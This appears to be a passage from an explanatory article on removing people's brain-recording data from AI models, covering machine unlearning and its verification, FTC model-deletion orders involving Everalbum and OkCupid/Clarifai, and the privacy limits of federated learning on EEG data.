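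The method is exact for an average, but it scales badly. REVE-Base has 69 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 4.8 quadrillion entries (69 million squared). Engineers would have to approximate it, and the error of a large neural network doesn't follow the simple curve that makes the formula reliable. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that the step also requires the Hessian of the remaining data. A company that had deleted its old recordings after training couldn't calculate that Hessian directly, so the paper looks for a method that works without the recordings.

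It is also hard to check whether unlearning worked. Suppose a model identifies Anna's sleep stages correctly 80% of the time, and a model retrained without her data is correct 70% of the time. After successful unlearning, the original model should also score about 70%. A score of 60% would mean that unlearning had removed too much, and the unusually low score could suggest that Anna had asked for her data to be removed. But the company only knows the target is 70% if it has done the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

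Even the right score doesn't prove that the information is gone. *The Unseen Threat* describes "residual knowledge", in which an unlearned model still recognizes slightly altered versions of examples it was meant to forget. Other researchers use relearning attacks, briefly training the model again to see whether the supposedly forgotten material comes back. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of how to diagnose forgetting, cites this work and a warning that poor tests of approximate unlearning can give "a false sense of privacy".

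Much of the research on unlearning uses image classifiers. No published test appears to have measured how well unlearning removes one person's data from a brain foundation model. EEG data could be especially difficult to remove, because a person's recordings share features that the model may also have learned from other people. A headband maker that promised to "unlearn" a customer's data today probably couldn't verify that it had done so.

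### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can avoid the technical problem of removing data from a model by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The FTC did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the embeddings it had computed from people's faces, and the models. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, argued in *FTC Proposes Precedent-Setting Face Recognition Settlement* that a company that kept such a model would keep the gains from its improper conduct. That reasoning fits brain data well, because a company loses little by deleting old recordings once it has a model that works without them.

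A second case, involving the dating site OkCupid, ended differently. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, contrary to its privacy policy and with no contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, Clarifai, which used the photos to train facial-recognition models, as reported in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

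Clarifai received the OkCupid photos in 2014, and the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. The settlement barred OkCupid from misrepresenting its data practices but didn't impose a fine or require any deletion. The agency hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified on April 7 that it had deleted the data and said it had deleted the models too, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. This shows that a company can remove a model completely when it chooses to, although the deletion came 12 years after the transfer.

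Deletion orders may become rarer. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that they were common under the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, and that companies including Weight Watchers and Amazon accepted them. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. The agency has also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order would unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). That order didn't concern training data, but the same reasoning would help a headband maker that wanted to keep its model.

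### Training on the user's own phone

A company can also send the model to the user's device instead of collecting the recordings. In the most private version, the phone downloads a finished model and adjusts it to the user's recordings, and nothing goes back to the company. The user can undo the training by deleting the adjusted copy. This would work well for making a personal sleep report more accurate, but it wouldn't help the company build a better model for everyone.

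Engineers use federated learning to train a shared model without collecting users' recordings. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The company averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and sends it out again.

The changes can still reveal something about the recordings. Take a very simple model that multiplies each EEG sample by a parameter and adds up the results to make a prediction. If the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, the gradient for each parameter is:

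gᵢ = 2 × (prediction − right answer) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is one EEG sample. The part before xᵢ is the same for every sample, so the list of gradients is the recording multiplied by a single number. If the samples are 3, −1 and 2 and that number is 0.5, the phone sends 1.5, −0.5 and 1. Anyone who sees the update can read off the shape of the waveform.

Real models are far more complicated, and an update usually combines many stretches of EEG, which makes reconstruction harder. But *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that attackers may still be able to approximate the original signals or infer personal traits from updates. The company can reduce the risk with encryption that reveals only the sum of many users' updates, or with differential privacy, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

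Federated learning can also require sending more data than uploading the recordings would. An update to all 69 million parameters of REVE-Base, at four bytes each, takes 276 megabytes, more than five times the 52 megabytes of a night's raw EEG from a Muse. The company could reduce this by compressing the updates or training only a small part of the model. Federated learning would let it avoid building a large central store of recordings that a hacker could steal or a buyer could acquire.

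Even so, the shared model would learn from people's brainwaves, and a person who later withdrew would face the same problem of removing their influence from it, so a company that trains this way should still ask for consent first.
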